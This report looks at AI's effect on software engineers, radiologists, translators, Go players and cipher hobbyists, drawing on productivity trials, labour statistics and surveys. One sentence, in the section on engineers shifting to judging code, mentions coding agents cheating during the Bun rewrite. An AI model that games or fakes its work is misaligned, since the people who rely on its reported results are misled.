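Engineers have told researchers for years that AI makes them faster. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The plausible range for the slowdown was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent. The result was surprising at the time, but the tools tested are now very old.

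The table shows what METR has found since. Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| When people did the work | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | AI allowed or forbidden at random, 16 developers | +19% time |
| From August 2025 | Same method, 10 of the original developers | −18% (range −38% to +9%) |
| From August 2025 | Same method, 47 new developers | −4% (range −15% to +9%) |
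| January 2026 | An AI model's estimate of the time saved, from 5,305 records of agent use | 1.5 to 13 times faster |
| March 2026 | Survey about the value of work done with AI | twice as valuable |
| Published November 2026 | Newer or older AI model at random, one fixed task | newer model 1.8 times as fast |

The second trial is hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call its data an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150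 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves a quarter of the time overall. If the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no benefit. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the trial's figures, but they don't show by how much.

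Other methods avoid this problem but have their own. For the January estimate, METR (2026) had an AI model guess how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the records came from just seven members of its own staff. In the March survey, people also said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier, when the first trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different and value is not the same as speed, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the newer answers as well. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR (2026) suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind.

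The most recent experiment is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The comparison is cleaner because nobody could choose an easier task. But nobody worked without AI, so the experiment measures how much the tools have improved, not how much they help compared with working by hand.

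Estimates of time saved, including those for the two rewrites, have another weakness. Epoch AI argues that counting the hours it would take to write AI-generated code by hand overstates the gain, because people wouldn't have written some of that code without AI. Sumner's estimate of three engineers working for a year is an example. Anthropic would never have paid three engineers to do this, so it didn't save their salaries. It got a more reliable program for $165,000, which is a real benefit but probably worth less than those salaries.

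### The review bottleneck

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on companies. It uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just adopted a tool with those that hadn't yet. Agents and tools that suggest code both made coding more productive, but only part of the gain carried through to the amount of software the firms produced.

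They trace the shortfall for agents to code review, in which colleagues check a change before merging it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more changes needed revision. Suppose, for illustration, that a change takes six hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to two hours, the total falls from eight hours to four, so the team is twice as fast even though writing is three times as fast. If review then takes three hours because the code is harder to trust, the total is five hours and the team is only 1.6 times as fast.

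Microsoft's .NET team also found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck. Its AI agent opened 878 pull requests in ten months, and the team merged 535 of them. Better instructions raised the agent's success rate from 41.7 to about 71 per cent. Mathematicians face the same bottleneck in refereeing, but a software company can pay its reviewers.

### Jobs for junior engineers

Chen and Stratton found that the gains from AI did not fully reach employment either. So these firms poorly fit the simplest forecast, in which a company whose engineers write code twice as fast dismisses half of them. Companies can still change whom they hire without changing total employment. If five junior engineers leave and the company replaces them with five experienced ones, employment stays the same and average pay rises, even though nobody has had a raise and there are five fewer jobs for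 graduates.

Junior engineers are the most likely to lose out because they have traditionally learned by working on small bugs, tests and old code that needs clearing out, much as PhD students learn from their first problems. Agents do these tasks best. On .NET, the agent succeeded in 84.7 per cent of clean-up and removal tasks but only 54.5 per cent of those meant to improve performance, and it struggled with decisions about how to organise a system.

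Stanford economists reported in 2025 that, in American payroll records, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers had kept growing. AI is only one possible cause. Agents that could finish a whole task became common in 2025, well after the decline began. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made companies less willing to pay for projects that would earn money years later. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. From 2022 to 2025, American tax law made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years.

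These causes could hurt young people more than older ones even without AI, because companies that need to save money often stop hiring before they lay anyone off. Interest rates have since come down from their peak, and Congress reversed most of the tax change in 2025. Junior hiring should therefore recover if rates and taxes were the main causes, but keep falling as AI agents improve if the agents are the main cause. Studies that compare many occupations can help separate these explanations. Companies' explanations for layoffs are poor evidence, because executives would rather tell investors that AI is the reason than admit to weak sales.

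More software could also mean more work for engineers. Neither rewrite put a team out of work, because neither company would have hired one to do it. Engineer's Codex gives other examples of companies using AI for chores they had put off for years. But the same article also describes a core team of six engineers rebuilding Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks. Employment will grow only if demand for software grows faster than the amount each engineer can produce, and the new jobs may not go to beginners.

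### How developers have responded

Most developers now use AI, with surveys putting the share at around 90 per cent. They don't all trust it. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. Some have also become dependent on particular models. When a journalist met Sumner to ask about the Bun port, Sumner didn't want to say much because American export controls had put Fable out of action, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

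Open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a freely available program, have been among the most hostile to AI-written code. Many are volunteers, and anyone can send them code. Before AI, writing a change took enough effort to discourage most people who didn't understand the program. Now a stranger can produce a plausible change in minutes, and the maintainer has to find out whether it works. The Gentoo Linux project banned AI-written contributions in 2024, and by 2025 Zig, the language that Bun left, had a similar rule. Early in 2026 curl, a program for transferring data that billions of devices use, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

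These rules are as hard to enforce as an "AI-free" label on a mathematics paper, because good AI-written code looks like code written by people. They may still work reasonably well, since maintainers mainly want to discourage people who send in code they haven't read, and those people are the easiest to spot. The .NET team could be more welcoming because its own engineers chose the agent's tasks and Microsoft paid them to review the results.

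At companies, engineers are moving from writing code to specifying and judging it. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, described this shift in a podcast interview reported in 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*. He advises engineers to agree on what software should do and which rules it must never break, and to worry less about the code itself. OpenAI requires an automatic security check on every pull request and blocks those that fail. Sottiaux thinks AI is already better than people at finding errors in code, so human reviewers should discuss whether a change is worth making. He has a product to sell, and Chen and Stratton found that reviewers did more work after firms adopted coding agents. But the firms they studied may not have had reviewing tools as good as OpenAI's, and the burden on reviewers could ease as such tools spread.

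In Abbott's terms, engineers would be giving up their claim to write code and keeping their claim to decide what is worth building and whether the result is good. The Fields medallists took a similar position when they argued that a correct proof still needs mathematicians to understand it. Engineers may find it easier to get paid for their judgment, because a company that ships faulty software loses customers. But Sumner could tell when agents were cheating partly because he had spent a year writing the original Bun by hand. A beginner who goes straight to supervising agents won't have that experience.

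## Radiologists and translators

Years before AI could write a large program or prove a new theorem, people predicted that software would replace translators and radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In late 2026, American hospitals pay radiologists more than ever and still can't find enough of them. Translators still have work, but agencies often pay them at most half as much to correct a machine translation as to translate the text from scratch.

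### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Radiology looked easy to automate because the images are digital and researchers can check a program's answers against known diagnoses. A year later, CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025).

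The ten years of Hinton's forecast are now up, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton explained in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. This narrower forecast has held up better, at least in benchmark tests, but it never justified the advice to stop training radiologists. An American radiologist trains for five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped around 2022, during a shortage.

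Surveys agree that radiologists' pay is rising but differ on the amount. Medscape, a medical news site, puts average pay in 2025 at $571,000, up 9 per cent in a year. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, puts it at $609,684, up 6.6 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. The average maximum in job advertisements was higher, at $672,000 in early 2026, but AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* notes that these are asking prices. Mousa gives $520,000 for 2024, which Medscape later corrected to $526,000 (Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*).

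In Britain the shortage is worse but the jobs are less secure. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every department answered, finds 32 per cent fewer consultants than patients need, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. The College represents radiologists, so it has a reason to argue for more of them. Departments don't always have the funding to hire the consultants they need, and 38 per cent had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Some American radiologists worry that talk of AI replacing them will put medical students off the specialty. That doesn't seem to have happened in Britain, where there were about 11 applications for each training post in 2025, compared with 4 in 2013.

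### More than a thousand approved tools

The shortage arose even though developers have built plenty of AI software for radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI medical devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* counted 1,614 after the September 2026 update, about 76 per cent of them for radiology. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counted 1,524 to the end of March, including 1,164 for radiology. Only a year or so earlier, Mousa wrote of "over 700" radiology models.

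FDA approval does not necessarily show that a tool benefits patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices in one study went through the FDA's lighter 510(k) process. A manufacturer using this process generally has to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market, but not that patients do better. Researchers at MIT found registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for 0.3 per cent of the cleared radiology tools (AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*).

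Most of these tools look for one thing in one kind of image. A program might search a chest CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan, for lung nodules and ignore a broken rib. To cover a day's work, a radiologist would need dozens of programs. Mousa found that about 60 per cent of models dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a tool is used at a hospital with different equipment or patients. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labelled surgical staples as bleeding, because both show up as bright streaks.

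Even an accurate detection program can add to radiologists' work. If 10 of 1,000 people scanned have cancer, a program that catches 9 of the cancers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy people will raise about 59 alarms. About 50 of them will be false, and a radiologist has to check them all. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for medical AI at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down.

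The British census supports Langlotz. Three-quarters of departments use AI, most often to help interpret images. Among those that use it for this purpose, 13 per cent report a lighter workload, 15 per cent report a heavier one, and the rest see no change. For software that drafts reports, 24 per cent report a lighter workload, but only 11 per cent of departments had it. The College began collecting these answers in September 2025 and asked about the previous 12 months, so the tools they describe are now at least a year old. Andrew Moriarity, an American radiologist, compares the situation to early self-driving cars, which needed more people than ordinary cars. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), he says medical AI is closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are in 2026.

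### Mammograms and the $7 payment

Radiologists had already been disappointed by earlier software. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Trials had suggested that radiologists found more cancers with it. From 2001 Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, paid $7 extra for each screening mammogram read with the software, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms.

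The results in ordinary clinics were poor. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Those seven carried out 20 per cent more biopsies (tissue samples taken for testing) but did not find more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Doctors who read a set of films with the computer's prompts found barely half the cancers, while another group who read the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clear. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

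The episode shows that a payer can spread a medical tool widely before anyone knows whether it works. MedScout, a company that sells data on the medical market, found that payment determines which imaging tools become common, and that hospitals buy AI to get through more scans with the radiologists they have, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

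### Who may read a scan

Medicare and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A hospital that let software do this reading alone would save the doctor's fee but lose its own payment for the scan.

The FDA also separates software that assists a doctor from software that works alone. The second kind must detect when it shouldn't give a result, for example because an image is blurred or comes from an unusual scanner. IDx-DR, one of the few programs allowed to work alone, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, needs two photographs of a set quality, and must otherwise refer the patient to a specialist.

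Liability is a further obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts. A fault in a program could harm many more patients than one careless doctor, because it could affect everyone the program examines, in every hospital that uses it. Many insurers therefore cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. The insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR got round the problem by promising to compensate clinics for the program's mistakes if the clinics follow the instructions exactly. A company selling a much broader product might hesitate to make that promise.

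In Abbott's terms, radiologists have an unusually well-defended jurisdiction, because regulators, public insurers and malpractice insurers all insist on a doctor. Employers might not insist on one. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if the rules allowed it (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*).

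### More scans and other duties

Radiologists have also benefited from rising demand. When hospitals changed from film to digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 98 per cent more productive on CT scans within a year, and nobody lost a job. Once doctors could get results in a day and a half instead of more than three days, they ordered more scans. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent from 2000 to 2008. In England, complex scans increased by 9 per cent in the latest year, while the number of British consultant radiologists grew by 4.3 per cent.

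Reading scans is also only part of the job. Radiologists advise other doctors, decide which scans are appropriate, teach, and sometimes operate on patients guided by live images. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. In the British census the figure is 48 per cent, including time spent reading with trainees.

The College's figures imply that Britain needs the equivalent of about 7,200 full-time consultants and has about 4,900. If AI halved the time they spend reading scans and nothing else changed, Britain would need about 5,500, still several hundred more than it has. If AI did all the reading alone, their other duties would require only about 3,700, leaving more than 1,000 consultants too many. Faster reading therefore does not threaten British radiologists for now, but a change in the rule that a doctor must read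 the scan could. Radiologists who do little but read scans are the most exposed. Companies that report on scans remotely are now the main employer of 654 consultants, about a tenth of the British total and more than double the number five years ago.

### General-purpose models and scans

General-purpose AI could directly remove only one of these obstacles, the narrowness of the approved tools, because a doctor can show the same model any kind of image. *Radiology's Last Exam*, published in September 2025, tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent, and GPT-5, the best general-purpose model at the time, 30 per cent. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 per cent, more than the trainees.

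Developers have since replaced both models, and the current ones probably do better. But even a perfect score on the 50 puzzles wouldn't show that a model can do a radiologist's daily work, because every case in the test had something wrong with it. In a normal day, most scans show nothing serious, and the reader has to spot the few that do without raising dozens of false alarms. A model would have to do this on large numbers of ordinary scans from many hospitals, a test that the mammogram software failed.

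To prepare for such products, the FDA asked in 2026 for comments on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, including agents. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, it proposed to assess a system's competence with benchmarks and then confirm the result in clinical use. This is more like examining a doctor than approving a lung-nodule detector, and it could eventually allow the approval of a model that reads every kind of scan. Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that some new medical practices call themselves "AI-native" and claim to make radiologists more efficient, though they still employ radiologists. So far, general-purpose models haven't visibly reduced the number of radiology jobs or radiologists' pay.

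### What radiologists' organisations want

Katz's remark drew quick replies. The Doctors Council, a union whose members work in his hospitals, asked management in April to "value healers over algorithms" (Doctors Council (2026)). Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health service, told a meeting of radiologists that the idea was unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

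The Royal College of Radiologists has a more detailed position. It wants the government to pay for AI that does administrative work, radiologists to lead the use of clinical tools, and hospitals to avoid any tool that hasn't been shown to improve care. It also wants more training posts. This would have AI do the paperwork while doctors continued to make diagnoses, which suits the profession. The plan is also consistent with the census, in which report-drafting software saved the most work.

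Training is the weaker point in radiologists' position. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, suggests that AI may be closing off entry to an occupation even when the occupation itself survives. Jones and a co-author run programmes that train hospital staff, and they offer little evidence about AI itself. But something similar is happening in Britain, where hospitals send many simpler scans to outside companies. Of the doctors who run radiology departments there, 55 per cent worry that trainees are losing opportunities to learn as a result. If AI took the simple scans, trainees would lose the same practice.

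### Google Translate and translators' jobs

Public insurers don't require a licensed translator to read a text before they pay for its translation. Anyone can use a free translation app, and customers often can't tell how good the result is because they usually can't read the original.

The best-known estimate of how machine translation affected translators' jobs comes from a 2025 study by Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey, economic historians at Oxford. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Its use varied widely between places, and translator employment grew more slowly where people used it most, as expected if machine translation displaces translators.

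This correlation could have another cause. A city that attracts many immigrants, for example, might have more people using the app and more demand for interpreters, which would hide some of the damage. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects translators' jobs only by changing how much people use the app. A hypothetical example is a mobile network that reached some cities earlier for technical reasons. Any difference in jobs caused by the network's arrival would then have to come from the app. This method gave the same answer as the simple comparison.

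Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that each extra percentage point of Google Translate use in a city went with about 0.7 points less growth in translators' employment, for example 9.3 per cent instead of 10. Nationally, this adds up to roughly 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023, mostly posts that were never created. That is still a lot for an occupation with fewer than 80,000 employees in official statistics, including interpreters. Demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs also fell.

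The study may miss part of the effect because it compares local markets, and a translator in Ohio can work for a client in Paris. Its data end in 2023, so the estimate almost entirely reflects Google Translate and doesn't capture the effects of ChatGPT and its successors.

Later figures suggest that things have got worse. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 newsletter, reports that the share of Americans who work as translators or interpreters is almost 20 per cent below its peak, that the number has fallen markedly in the past five years, and that their typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy. This seems to conflict with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which put translators' and interpreters' median pay in May 2024 at $59,440, above the $49,500 for all occupations. The difference is probably because very high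 salaries raise the average but barely affect the median, so translators can earn more than the typical worker but less than the average.

### Post-editing

Employee pay figures leave out freelancers, whom most translation agencies use. Many agencies have stopped paying them to translate from scratch and now offer them post-editing work, in which they compare a software-generated draft with the original and correct it.

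A bad translation program might turn "break a leg", said to an actor in a film, into a wish for injury, and any editor would notice. A better program might write a smooth sentence that wrongly makes an old friend sound formal, which the editor will find only by reading both versions closely. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that post-editing, the work of correcting machine translations, is two or three times harder than translating and pays half as much.

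| Work | Earlier rate | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| English subtitles into Czech, one large agency | $5 per minute of video | $1.50, for post-editing |
| Legal, financial and academic texts, several agencies | full rate per word | about half, for post-editing |
| Written translation in China | 350–500 yuan per thousand characters | usually 150–200 yuan or less |
| High-level interpreting, one Chinese company | 3,500 yuan per day | up to 8,000 yuan |

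The first two rows come from the Financial Times and the others from a Chinese report from 虎嗅网, *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), which draws on interviews with four translators. The rows are individual cases, not averages.

At the old subtitling rate of $5 a minute, a translator who got through six minutes of video in an hour earned $30. At $1.50 a minute, a translator has to get through 20 minutes of video in an hour to earn the same. Post-editing can be faster than translating, but few careful editors could work more than three times as fast, so they must accept less money or check less thoroughly. Many experienced translators now refuse the work, according to the Financial Times, and less skilled people replace them. Some companies have started to leave out the editor.

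### What a headcount misses

These changes need not show up in the number of translators. According to the Chinese translation industry's 2026 report, about 6.87 million people work in the occupation, 0.9 per cent more than a year earlier, but the industry's output fell in 2025, so slightly more people were sharing less income. In *AI抢走翻译员"饭碗"？*, 樊 (2026) reports that Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing, warned against too much pessimism because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. That is a fair point about the industry, but translators don't receive those companies' income. Post-editing now accounts for about 40 per cent of translation tasks in China, and machines do nearly 30 per cent with no human help.

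Part-time work hides losses too. Two of the four people in the 虎嗅网 report now translate only as a sideline, and they may well still be counted as practitioners. Official American figures mostly miss freelancers, who are probably the worst hit. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The official figures also combine translators with interpreters, whom a hospital or a court may still need in the room. Interpreters also have problems that have little to do with AI. *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (Lingua Media Connect, 2026) links the low pay and insecurity of interpreters in British public services to the outsourcing of their work.

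Surveys show the change in income more directly. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, asked its translator members about generative AI. It found that 36 per cent said they had already lost work to it, 43 per cent said it had reduced their income, and more than three-quarters expected it to do so in future. The respondents were volunteers, as in the MIT survey of mathematicians, and the survey predates most of the improvement in the models.

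Beginning translators are in the worst position. According to 虎嗅网, newcomers in China used to gain experience from cheap, simple jobs. Those jobs now go to AI or pay 30 to 40 yuan per thousand characters, and clients with better work want people with years of experience. One of the best-known American translation schools, in Monterey, will close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Many people in the field blame AI, but the closure alone doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

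### Why translators had less protection

Translators' associations can't forbid the use of AI, so they have mostly tried to influence how people use it. The Society of Authors wants companies to ask permission and pay before they train models on its members' work. The American Translators Association has published a "verification chain" for members in its magazine, The ATA Chronicle. Such guidance may help good translators show clients what careful checking involves, but it doesn't require agencies to pay for that checking.

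The Financial Times offers one explanation for the difference between translators and software engineers. In software, AI took over the typing and left engineers the interesting decisions, whereas in translation it took over the creative part and left the checking. This seems right for those two professions but doesn't explain radiology. Interpreting images is a radiologist's central skill, and a radiologist who checks a program's findings does much the same work as a post-editor. The radiologist still gets the full fee because the insurer pays for a doctor's reading whether or not software helped, while a translation agency sets its own rate for checking.

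Some translators have clients who need a person to take responsibility for the text. The founder of the Chinese interpreting company moved into medical work, where confidentiality and expert knowledge matter, and her company's income has recovered to 600,000 or 700,000 yuan a year after falling by half in the pandemic. Peng says that no reputable publisher prints unedited machine translations. But publishers are free to change this practice, while an American hospital would need the payment rules changed before it could stop using radiologists.

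## Go players, cipher solvers and game decompilers

Much of pure mathematics, unlike radiology or translation, isn't work that somebody else needs done, so mathematicians who wonder what AI will leave them often look to people who do something difficult largely for its own sake. Chess is the usual example, but Go provides better evidence because players have recorded their games for centuries and the computer's victory has a precise date. In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose AI also overtook people at two hobbies, solving historical ciphers and rebuilding the source code of old video games. Professional Go has continued for ten years since computers became unbeatable, whereas the two hobbies were in trouble within weeks.

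### After AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board than the other. China, Japan and South Korea have Go schools and professional players. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, four games to one. Experts had thought this was at least ten years away, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

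AlphaGo and successors such as KataGo, which players now use for training, are specialised programs. Go can therefore show how people react when a machine overtakes them, but not how quickly a general-purpose model will move from one field to the next.

AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, went against principles that players learn as children. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects first-hand accounts, reports that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017 and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

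Lee at first thought he had to study more. But in November 2019 he retired, at 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not beat. He later said that he no longer enjoyed the game. He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Few leading players followed him. Shin Jin-seo, a teenager when AlphaGo won, became the dominant player of the next decade by studying with AI so closely that his nickname is a pun on the Korean for "artificial intelligence".

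Shin's prize money suggests that top players can still earn a lot. He won more than 1.4 billion won (about $1.1 million) in 2022, slightly more than the Korean record Lee had set in 2014, although prices had risen by about a seventh in between. His winnings don't show how ordinary professionals are doing, since many of them live mainly from teaching. AlphaGo's victory made the game famous, as Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Yet Myongji University in South Korea, which had offered a degree in Go since the 1990s, decided to stop admitting students to it from 2025. Young Koreans had been losing interest in Go since well before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo probably didn't cause the decline or reverse it.

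AI also made cheating easy. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old professional, for a year because she had used an AI program in an online match. Two years later the Chinese player Yang Dingxin publicly accused an opponent of cheating. The Chinese association found no evidence and suspended Yang instead. Players who do unusually well now attract suspicion, and organisers have to keep phones and other devices out of the playing room.

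### Thinking or memorising

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the Go program KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated the player's chance of winning after either one. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo gives its own choice a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's a 49 per cent chance, the player's move scores 97.

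To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already on record. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new move was move 10 scores 50 and one whose first new move was move 25 scores 35.

The quality of Go players' moves had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Ordinary moves each improved by about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this would add roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved. Players also left known sequences earlier. Before AI, the move that broke from the sequence was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse.

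Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised what the programs do. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where players could not have memorised the right reply because 99 per cent of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, as if those games had been played before AlphaGo, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

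These tests rule out pure recitation, but memory could still explain more of the improvement than they suggest. A professional can learn from a program how to play in one corner and use the idea when the full board position is new. But recognising where the idea applies takes judgement, and people learned Go in much the same way before computers. Players probably got better at thinking about Go partly by borrowing better ideas.

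Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the improvement. An earlier study by some of them, which *Computers and chess masters* summarises, comes closer to answering this. South Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Younger players gained most. According to *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, AI seems to have narrowed differences in innate ability in shogi, or Japanese chess, and led players to retire earlier.

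Newer work is less clear about how much AI changed the style of play. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe a downside, a loss of diversity in the game as knowledge advanced. Beheim studied openings in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption from AI. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding, because Beheim's analysis relies on the first two moves, where there is little room for invention. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, so AI cannot have started the decline.

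In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when a single move could affect many parts of the board. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as a network and used KataGo to estimate how strongly their fates depended on one another. In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level, close to that of Go programs. Players' general improvement can't explain the increase, since among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger.

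But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time. Those programs still needed a head start of several stones to beat a professional, so professionals could learn little from them. AI probably accelerated a change in style that had already started for other reasons.

### Ciphers

A cipher turns a message into symbols that only someone with the key can turn back. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) explains one that the German army used in the First World War. The sender writes the 26 letters and ten digits into a six-by-six table, in an order that depends on a secret word. The rows and columns are labelled A, D, F, G, V and X, and each letter or digit is replaced by the labels of its row and column, so R might become GD. The sender then shuffles these labels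 with another key. The table alone can have about 4 × 10^41 arrangements, but nearly all of them would decode a long message into gibberish. If an arrangement produces several lines of sensible German, the solver can be fairly sure it is the right one.

This made historical ciphers a good target for models that can write their own programs and test one guess after another. As recently as June 2026, *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* examined how ChatGPT performed on encrypted postcards, most of which used simple ciphers. In September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, solved a First World War message from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers.

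GPT-6 Astra also broke a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account by Crypto Cellar Research, whose website lists unbroken messages. Carter Leffer asked the model only whether it could break any of them. It picked the most promising message, guessed that the place name Rosenow appeared in it twice in a row, wrote software to simulate the machine, and searched for settings that fitted the guess until it found the key.

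Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used the same model to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter, two dozen lines on the positions of French and allied troops, was in an online archive. Church spent a few evenings on it and needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The model took six hours. Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check the solution.

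Within about a month, by mid-October, people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list. He was excited to see old problems solved but had "mixed feelings" because AI had apparently solved them so easily. A fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo expects a few ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little related material for AI to work with.

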